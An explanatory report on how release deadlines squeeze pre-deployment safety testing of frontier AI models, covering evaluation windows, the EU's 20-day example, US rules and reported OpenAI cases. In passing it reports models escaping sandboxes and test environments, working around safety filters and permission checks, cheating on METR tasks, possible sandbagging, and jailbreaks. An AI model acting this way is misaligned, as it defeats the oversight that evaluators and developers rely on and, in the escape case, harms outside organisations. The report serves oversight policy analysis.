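# Release schedules and the time given to safety evaluation before AI models are deployed

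## What has to happen between a trained model and its release?

Pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before the developer releases it. The models that matter most here are large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to write prose and computer code. Many people now also use them as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test whether their new models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network, and whether the models' safeguards work.

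Twelve developers had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR found that nine of the policies cover the timing or frequency of evaluations, and that nine set conditions for halting a deployment. But a policy can require a test without setting aside the weeks needed to run it. Those weeks have to come out of the release schedule, and much of the evaluation happens near the end of it.

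### The last stretch before a release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 documents a recent example of the work done before release. A system card is a developer's published report on its safety tests of a model. This one is dated 1 September 2026 and is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos have the same weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos, which has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, is offered to vetted users.

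Evaluation can start before training ends. Engineers save versions of the model at intervals, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them snapshots), and evaluators can begin on a late checkpoint and repeat the important tests on the final model. Anthropic had test results from two partly trained snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 as well as from the final model, according to a passage of the model's card quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Starting early saves calendar time, but results from a checkpoint may not hold for the released model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which followed in November 2026, Anthropic gave METR an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one, according to Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Testing a stronger version tends to overstate the risk, which is the safer mistake, but if the model improves after the test, the result will tend to understate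 the risk.

Safety training comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Anthropic trains the model further to act as an assistant that behaves in line with a written statement of values, which the company calls a constitution. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which evaluators need because a refusal hides what the model can do. In a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run a political or social influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive. Scores seemed to have reached the test's ceiling, and the targets were simulated people.

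Automated capability tests give the model tasks and use software to score its answers. Anthropic reports four tests of this general kind in cybersecurity alone, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. With enough computing power, a team can run many of them at once. Tests that involve people are slower to arrange because someone has to find experts and schedule their work. In passages that Zvi quotes, Anthropic describes having 16 participants work with Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 on a scenario about rare earths, after which graders scored the reports. Both kinds of test also depend on elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or extra training to get a model to show its full ability. An evaluator who does too little elicitation gets a low score and may think the model is safer than it is.

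Red teamers try to provoke failures, changing their approach according to what they find instead of following a set list of tasks. OpenAI now gives part of this job to AI agents, which alter a task or its surroundings, observe the response and try again, according to *How we measure alignment*. The company also runs fixed tests for known failures and monitors real use. It concedes that nobody can place a model in every situation it might meet. This makes red teaming hard to schedule, because it has no natural end and someone has to decide when to stop.

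Company staff often use a model before the public does, and their use also provides evidence about it. OpenAI required an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before internal use of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it began releasing in September 2026. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. A team that tests for two days could easily miss a failure that rare, and OpenAI also warns that such failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

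The safeguards also need testing. Many are classifiers, separate systems that screen requests and block the dangerous ones. A classifier can let a harmful request through or block a harmless one, and an adjustment that reduces one error may increase the other. Testers also look for jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to give answers it should refuse. In November 2026 OpenAI found that its new GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and it changed which high-risk requests they refuse, as Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. When a test finds a problem like this, engineers fix it and evaluators run the test again. A late fix may leave no time for the retest. OpenAI said that it had repaired a weakness in GPT-5.5 and that its own external red teaming had confirmed the repair. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, was unable to verify the final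 configuration, as Transformer reported in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

AISI is an external evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests the model. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, but outside testers also examined versions of the model, and their findings contributed to the launch decision. One tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was running in, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe arrangements that range from no access before release to more than 20 business days. They argue that with more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, debug them and re-run them. They add that longer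 evaluations take up the developer's staff time and could interfere with its release schedule.

Then somebody has to write up the results, and the writing can continue until the day of release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log for later amendments, and Zvi noticed that on launch day the company had reworded a passage about AI self-improvement.

The decision to release a model depends on judgement as well as scores. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. On that basis, it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable. A worse result could have led to stricter safeguards, a release to fewer users or a delay.

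These steps overlap in practice, but the final tests, the report and the decision all depend on a nearly finished model. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, meaning that their training data run up to that month. The final snapshot therefore cannot be older than June, which left at most three months for the work that depended on it.

### Estimates, target dates and commitments

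People who plan this work use the word "deadline" for estimates, target dates and commitments. An estimate is a forecast of how long the work will take, ideally a range with probabilities attached. For example, the head of an evaluation team might say that testing will probably take three weeks, with a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than five. A target date is the date somebody wants, as when the head of sales wants the model out before a conference on 1 December. If the chief executive then tells customers that they will have the model on 1 December, the company has made a commitment, which is a promise it can't break without consequences.

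An estimate should change when the evaluators learn something new about the work, not because the conference matters. A target can be sensible but unlikely to be met, and a company may choose to commit to it anyway, provided it knows the odds. But if a manager names the date before asking the team how long it needs, the team works out what answer the manager wants and presents the target as its estimate. Everyone in the company then wrongly believes they have a forecast.

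A single date also doesn't show how likely the evaluators are to finish by then. If they think they have an even chance of finishing by 1 December, a company that promises that date is as likely to miss it as to meet it. A more cautious company would promise the date by which the evaluators think they have a 90% chance of finishing. Even an honest estimate can still be wrong.

### Three ways to set the date

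A company can choose a release date because a rival is about to launch, or because customers or investors expect a product by then, and fit the work into the time left. This date-driven schedule lets marketing staff book their campaign and engineers reserve computing capacity, and it discourages people from polishing a product forever.

In an estimate-driven schedule, the company asks the people who will do the work how long each part should take, and sets the release date based on their answers. The date may still be firm once the company has announced it, but if the work takes longer than expected, a new estimate leads to a new date.

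The remaining option is to promise no date and release the model when it meets exit criteria, which are conditions the company set before testing began. Parts of existing safety policies resemble this. OpenAI's policy, in the version that METR quotes, forbids deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Meeting such criteria takes time. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI acknowledged in November that its safety-case process would slow its releases.

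Exit criteria protect testing time only to the extent that they are definite. A phrase like "sufficiently reduced" leaves room for argument, and people argue differently when a launch is a week away. Zvi makes a related complaint that when scores rose on Anthropic's biological tests of Mythos 5.2, the company judged the rise too small to cross its next threshold, but readers could not tell what score would have crossed it. A company can also combine the methods, for example by using estimates to choose a likely date and exit criteria to decide, when the date comes, whether to keep it.

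### A two-week slip

A twelve-week plan might allow nine weeks for training, then three for evaluation. If training runs two weeks late and the release date doesn't change, the evaluators have one week.

Training overran its nine-week schedule by two weeks, or 22%, which cut evaluation from three weeks to one, a loss of 67%. This did not require anyone to decide that safety mattered less than the launch. By the time the delay became visible, the trainers had already used their weeks, so the two weeks could only come from work that had not yet started. Any activity scheduled last, such as writing the user manual, would lose time in the same way.

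Losing testing time does more harm than it seems to, because fixes also have to be tested. Suppose a round of tests takes one week and a fix takes half a week. In three weeks, the company can test the model, fix it and test it again, with half a week left for the report and the decision. If it has only one week, it can run just the first round. If it then finds a serious problem, it must release the model with the problem, release it with an untested fix, or delay the release.

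With an estimate-driven schedule, the company would move the release to the end of week 14 and the evaluators would keep their three weeks. With exit criteria, the evaluators would start in week 12 and finish when the model met the conditions, perhaps in week 14 or much later. A company that insists on releasing in week 12 can partly make up for the lost evaluation time by testing checkpoints during training or by adding staff and computing power, but neither gives the evaluators the finished model any sooner.

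To judge whether this happens at AI laboratories, and whether schedules built from the evaluators' own estimates would prevent it, we have to rely on the record of recent releases and on research into other software projects, where missed deadlines have a much longer history. No known study compares the two kinds of schedule inside an AI company.

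## How much time do evaluators get, and how much do the rules ask for?

Developers seldom publish how long their own staff spent testing a model, but system cards and evaluators' reports sometimes give the dates on which outside evaluators received it. These dates are the closest thing to a public record of testing time. An evaluation window runs from an evaluator's first access to a model until its release, or until the results are due.

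*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, collects these dates for models released between March 2023 and April 2026. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research. Miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, but advises readers to verify anything important against the original sources. That caution is warranted, because the list credits "Stein et al." with a sentence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Charnock and colleagues wrote. METR's report confirms the dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. Most of the other figures in the table below are based on the passages that miclchen quotes.

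The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart of the UK's AISI. Apollo Research tests whether models might covertly work against their developers' intentions, and SecureBio tests what they can do in biology. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Access | Time worked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began in August 2022 | – | OpenAI's system card, in miclchen |
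| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside red teamers | From early March 2024 | Until late June, after the release | OpenAI's system card, in miclchen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | From 3 September | Until 9 September | METR's report, in miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | – | OpenAI's system card, in miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | Mostly a single week | METR's report, in miclchen |
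| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Both companies' reports, in miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July | Three weeks | METR's report, in miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | From 22 September | Less than a week | miclchen; Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From 4 November | Two weeks | METR |
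| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | From 13 November | 8 days | Anthropic's system card, in miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red teaming | Anthropic's system card, in miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | – | Anthropic's system card, in miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | – | Anthropic's system card, in miclchen |
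| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | From 24 January | Less than the time to launch | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two checkpoints | 2 to 9 April | OpenAI's system card, in miclchen |

The two figures for o3 may be the same, since three working weeks contain 15 working days. The list has only one Google DeepMind model, Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024), which outside groups could test for "a number of weeks".

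### Is the time getting shorter?

The first rows and the last measure different things, so they don't establish that testing time has fallen from months to days. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before the release, but the experts didn't necessarily have seven months to test it. Red teamers worked on various snapshots of GPT-4o over several months, about six weeks of which came after the launch, and it is unknown how long any one red teamer had. The three working days for Opus 4.6 were the time one institute had to test one model.

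The access period was also longer than the time evaluators spent working. METR got GPT-5 four weeks before its release, worked on it for three weeks, and shared preliminary results six days before launch. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on a Saturday and a second on the following Monday. It later indicated that its testing time was shorter than the gap between access and launch, and it gave no formal assessment of the model.

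Company staff may have tested the same models for much longer than any outside evaluator. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes an initial period of restricted use before staff could use the model widely as a coding agent. The table excludes this internal time, so a short period for outside evaluators doesn't prove that a model had little testing overall.

The published windows may not be typical either. As miclchen points out, many models had outside evaluations of undisclosed length. Evaluators have a particular reason to mention how long they had when it was too short, which would make the public record look worse than the usual practice. But developers have some control over what evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions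 as a result.

Comparisons of testing time are fairer when the evaluator and developer stay the same. METR's time with OpenAI's models mostly increased, from six days for o1-preview in 2024 and seven for GPT-4.5 to about three weeks each for o3 and GPT-5. It had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it could reuse much of its earlier reasoning because it considered that model a small step beyond GPT-5. AISI received Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch and tested Opus 4.5 for eight days, but its time then fell to three working days for Opus 4.6. Both series include only a few models.

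So the record doesn't support a trend for the whole industry, but it does show that outside evaluators get little time. From o1-preview onwards, every window in the table with a definite length is four weeks or less, and most are close to one week. A late checkpoint, a shortage of evaluators or a fixed launch date could each leave an evaluator with a week. The dates alone don't show which of these was the cause, so finding out requires accounts from people inside the companies.

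AISI got no time to test some models released after those in the table. Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. It was the first time AISI had no part in the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later that month, Politico's sources said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee chair that the institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

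In November 2026, OpenAI signed a different kind of agreement with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo are to work inside the company for four months. That is far longer than outside evaluators have been given at any time since o1-preview. But the first assessments concern models during training and internal use, so the four months don't lead up to a particular release.

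### What an evaluator can do in one week or four

Time is one of three things that Charnock and colleagues separate when they describe an evaluator's access. The others are how deeply the evaluator can look into the model and how much the developer reveals about it. They combine these two into three levels:

- At the first level, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers, but they get little information about how the developer built or tested it. Charnock and colleagues think this might be enough for a minor update.
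- The second level adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. They also learn more about its training and safeguards. This might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
- The third level gives full access to the internals along with comprehensive information. It might suit a very large jump in ability, or a release that depends on the evaluation's results.

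Deeper access probably also takes more time to use. An evaluator who wants to train a model to reveal a hidden ability has to prepare the training data, run the training, and test the resulting model.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can try basic prompts, run public tests and use tools they already have. They usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one to the model, build the software the model needs to work as an agent, or repeat failed runs. A longer window allows all of this and lets evaluators repeat successful tests to see how much the scores vary. Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays the same, so a longer window means more hours of expert work.

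METR had nine weekdays, counting the first and last, between first getting access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and sending OpenAI a preliminary report. It received an early checkpoint on Tuesday 4 November 2025 and sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model the next day. It received a second checkpoint on Friday 7 November and answers to the most important questions on 10 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was the final one. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun the evaluations. It sent the preliminary report on 14 November, so it had only three weekdays from the notice about the possible bug, counting the day of the notice and the day of the report.

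The main test measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR used another AI model to check 385 runs for cheating. The checker flagged 27, and METR's staff read those and judged 14 to be real cheating. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, and the top of the likely range from ten hours to six. A team with enough time to run the tests but not to read the results would have published the higher figure.

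METR had to limit the scope of some of its work. It checked only 81 transcripts for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and said it hoped to examine the reasoning from all its main tests in future. It left out the risk that a model might sabotage work inside its developer's laboratory, because a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with the developer. It also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, including one that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.

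Extra days would not have solved every problem. METR's final estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% range of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so repeating the same tasks would narrow the range only a little. METR needs more long tasks, and to use them in a two-week window, it has to build and test them before the model arrives.

Evaluation errors can also go uncorrected until after launch. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench 19 days after releasing the model, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. HealthBench tests answers about health, not dangerous abilities, but the same kind of mistake could affect a test of dangerous abilities.

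Even a very short test can be decisive if it finds a failure. Transformer reported that AISI's experts needed six hours of red teaming to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works for many different requests. Finding nothing in those six hours would have been weak evidence that the safeguards worked. If a model fails at random once in every 10,000 responses, testers would need about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Software may be able to collect that many in a short window, but human red teamers can't.

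### The 20-day standard

The European Union has the best-known standard for testing time. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes how developers can show they are meeting the safety duties in the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which includes the risk of helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

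A developer that signs the Code promises to give its evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk, the testing method and how new the method is. The drafters give "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

The Code gives 20 days only as an example, although Charnock and colleagues at one point call it a requirement. A developer could therefore argue that one of its tests needed less time. The Code does set fixed deadlines elsewhere. For example, a developer has to confirm its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages these risks, at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market.

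The example applies to a developer's full assessment before release. Lighter tests during training don't have to meet the same standard, and a developer needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still hold. The promise of enough time covers outside evaluators as well as the developer's own staff, so a developer that gave its own team 20 days and outsiders three would have to explain why three days were enough.

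There are two ways to do without outside evaluators. One is to search early and fail to find anyone qualified, for example after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The other is to show that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing model which the developer has good reason to consider safe. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for this:

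- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one on quick, up-to-date tests, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

The developer has to make this comparison separately for each kind of risk. That could be hard for a model like Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic found was better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5. Opus 5 might therefore meet the condition about scores when compared with Mythos 5. But Anthropic gave it the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that users at every access level could search source code for vulnerabilities. A developer that wanted the exemption would have to show that such a change didn't materially raise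 the risk. In this case, Anthropic did include outside testing, reporting cyber tests by AISI alongside its own.

The exemption is reasonable for small updates, but it means a quick test can determine whether a model needs a long one. If evaluators do too little elicitation in the quick test, a stronger model may look no more capable than the old one and be exempted from outside testing. The Code partly guards against this by telling developers to leave a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement errors.

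The same number appears in AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025. As miclchen quotes it, evaluators often need at least 20 business days to assess "substantially novel systems". Like the Code, AEF-1 therefore reserves the long window for models that are new in some important way. According to Charnock and colleagues, it also calls for enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing.

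GPT-5 comes closest to the standard among the recent models in the table. METR received access on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Counting the first day but not the day of release, METR had exactly 20 business days of access, which meets the standard. But it shared its preliminary results on 1 August, the 17th business day, so the documented work fell slightly short.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell much further short of the European example. AISI received an early snapshot on Monday 22 September 2025 and Anthropic launched the model the following Monday, which left five business days, a quarter of the time in that example. In a passage that miclchen quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that it had given "fairly short notice".

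This doesn't establish that Anthropic broke the Code, because its own staff may have worked longer and other outside evaluators may have had different terms. The EU began enforcing the AI Act's duties on these models only in August 2026, after every release in the table, so the table can't show whether enforcement changes how much time evaluators get.

### American rules

The US government has set a maximum, unlike the Code, which gives a minimum as an example. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that requires officials to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber abilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners.

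Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so a developer that offered the whole period would match the European example, but one that offered only three days would also be within the limit. The order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Officials finished the scheme in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the final version is more definite about time.

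In practice, the government can delay a launch even under a voluntary policy. Hashim (2026) recounts in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that in June 2026 it told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve customers one at a time and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Axios reported that the delay was partly meant to let the government finish building its own system for testing models. Hashim complains that officials were acting without a defined standard for when a model is safe to release. Such a delay may give evaluators more time, but they can't plan for it.

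CAISI also tests models under agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remain unreleased. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none. CAISI did not announce a minimum testing period. It said the agreements were flexible enough for it to respond quickly to advances in AI.

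Transformer reported in April 2026 that an Illinois bill would build on laws in California and New York by adding checks that companies follow their own safety policies. These checks would protect testing time only if the policies set aside a specific amount of it.

### Objections to a fixed minimum

A minimum of twenty business days could delay releases, a possible drawback that Charnock and colleagues accept. Twenty business days is four weeks, or 38% of the 73 days between Anthropic's releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If only one company observed the minimum, its rivals could launch during those four weeks.

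A four-week window for outside testing would delay each model by up to four weeks, and by less if the evaluators started on a late checkpoint. It doesn't have to reduce the number of models a company releases each year, because the company can train its next model while outsiders test the current one. The delay is still a drawback, but a rule that applied to every developer would spread it more evenly.

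A harder problem is that the model may change during the window. Charnock and colleagues warn that after 20 business days, the version evaluators tested may be too different from the one the developer releases. Somebody also has to decide when the 20 days begin. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, they would have ended on 1 December 2025 if counted from METR's first access, 4 December if counted from the arrival of the final checkpoint, and 9 December if counted from the notice about the bug, ignoring public holidays. OpenAI released the model in November, so waiting until any of these dates would have delayed the launch.

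Restarting the evaluation period after every change would give developers a reason not to fix a flaw found in the fourth week, but never restarting it would let them give evaluators a weak early version and release a much stronger one. A workable rule would probably have evaluators do most of their testing on a late checkpoint, then reserve a shorter period for the final model and its safeguards. The developer would have to start again only after a large change. The Code's test for "similarly safe" models could help define what counts as large, although its drafters wrote it to compare separate models. AISI could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, which suggests that the second period matters as much as the first.

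Critics can also object that no single number suits every model. Twenty days may be too long for a minor update and too short for a model whose new kind of ability nobody yet knows how to test. The Code allows for this by giving the number only as an example and by exempting similar models from outside testing. But this flexibility leaves the first judgement to the developer, which wants to launch. A fixed minimum would sometimes waste time, but outsiders could check whether a company had kept to it.

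Longer windows also need more people. Someone at the developer has to answer questions, arrange access and protect the company's secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate this and adopt standard terms, so that they don't negotiate each evaluation from scratch. That would help developers more than evaluators. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them. An organisation that wanted to test all three for 20 business days would have needed enough staff to test them at the same time, or else had to choose which to test properly.

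## Have commercial dates cut into evaluation time?

Evidence that a launch date shortened evaluation has to come from people inside the companies, or from documents that show how managers chose the date. Most detailed accounts are about OpenAI, and most come from staff who spoke to newspapers anonymously.

Four questions help in judging whether a release date cut into evaluation time. Did the company set the date before anyone decided how much testing the model needed? Did testers drop tests or leave them unfinished? Did they ask for more time? Did the company release the model on that date anyway? If the answer to all four is yes, that would be strong evidence that it did. One yes is weak evidence, because companies in every industry set launch dates early, and testers nearly always have more they would like to test.

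### GPT-4o's week of testing

The most detailed account is a July 2024 Washington Post article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, about OpenAI's release of GPT-4o that May. Three people told the Post that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, and that some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet it. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and testers then completed the tests in one week, despite complaints from employees.

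OpenAI had also arranged months of outside red teaming for GPT-4o, but testers squeezed the tests for the gravest harms into one week.

An unnamed OpenAI representative from the team that ran the tests said that a week was enough to complete them, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the company was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that the launch had been stressful but that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. Both sides agree that the schedule was tight. They disagree about whether it did any harm, though even the employees who complained had expected the model to pass.

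In April the team's representative had told company leaders that time would be short, and they agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that work could start as soon as the model was ready.

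The fallback meant that evaluators could reject the new version without cancelling the launch, which is much easier than asking a chief executive to give up a date. But it could only help with problems that a week of testing would reveal. There was also little time to interpret the results, as the team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews them and advises the company's leaders.

Two former employees have criticised OpenAI under their own names. Jan Leike, who had jointly led one of its safety teams, resigned days after the May launch and wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described safety work being rushed to meet a shipping date. He had resigned in February 2024, though, so his remark is evidence of haste before then, not in May.

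### The Financial Times report on o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, but some now had less than a week, which one current tester called "reckless". The Financial Times's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

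Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the change, since METR worked on o3 and o4-mini for about three weeks. But eight people described a change in the same direction, which is better evidence than the account of one disgruntled tester.

A more specific complaint concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. Evaluators fine-tune a model on biology, for example, to find out how dangerous a determined misuser could make it. OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The company's safety report on o3-mini mentioned a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o but gave no such results for newer models. Outsiders can check this complaint against OpenAI's publications, unlike a tester's impression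 of being hurried.

A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then released later versions. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, but only someone who has compared them can confirm this.

When the report appeared, OpenAI was preparing to release o3 the following week but had not set a date. The sources described a general rush to launch, which is harder to link to missed tests than a fixed deadline like GPT-4o's.

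### Does automation explain the shorter tests?

OpenAI replied to the Financial Times that automated testing had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that nobody had set a standard for work such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

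Automation can shorten some of the work. A set of 1,000 tasks that take an hour each would take one copy of a model almost six weeks, but 100 copies could finish all of them in ten hours. People still have to design new tests, read suspicious transcripts and fix the problems the tests reveal. METR's staff, for example, had to read the runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that software had flagged as cheating.

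The human work limits how much time automation can save. Suppose an evaluation takes 20 days, eight for automated tests and 12 for work by people. If the automated tests become ten times faster, the evaluation still takes almost 13 days. To finish in under a week, the company would have to add staff, automate more of the human work, or drop some of it. OpenAI has since begun to use AI agents for part of its red teaming, so its argument is stronger now than it was in 2025.

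But automation doesn't resolve the complaint about fine-tuning. Fine-tuning tests need custom data and outside experts, and running other tests faster doesn't show what the fine-tuning tests would have found. OpenAI could support its claim by publishing which tests it ran on GPT-4 and o3 and how long each took. The claim would hold if OpenAI ran the same tests on both models and finished them faster on o3.

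Efficiency also doesn't explain why the company would use the time it saved to launch sooner rather than to run more tests.

### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Google had just released Gemini 3 Pro, and Sam Altman had declared a "code red", telling staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman feared for the income OpenAI needed to pay for $1.4 trillion in deals.

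Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release of GPT-5.2 but was "not the reason it is coming out this week". Executives said that selected customers had been trying the model for several weeks. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, points out that this would mean the model was complete before the code red. That is fair evidence that OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in response to Google, but the company could still have brought the launch forward.

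Some OpenAI employees reportedly wanted GPT-5.2 released later. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025) and *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* both say this, in wording so similar that they probably rely on one earlier report. Both say the employees wanted time to improve the model, and neither mentions unfinished safety tests. OpenAI therefore hurried the release for commercial reasons, but there is no evidence that evaluation suffered.

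### The warnings about monitoring

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times published the most direct evidence so far that a release date had overridden a safety concern, in an article reprinted by DT Next. Two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures as a result. OpenAI's models later escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, and the company has conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

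Times reporters saw the messages, so this account is stronger than one that relies on memory. It also includes the executives' reason, which in the GPT-4o case we have to infer from the order of events. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and has slowed some of its AI development. In the reply that the Times printed, he didn't dispute the exchange. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, a conflict of interest that it discloses.

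The employees asked for better monitoring rather than a longer evaluation, but monitoring takes time to set up, and the executives refused to delay the tests for it. So a deadline can make testing less safe even when every planned test takes place.

The four cases give different answers to the questions:

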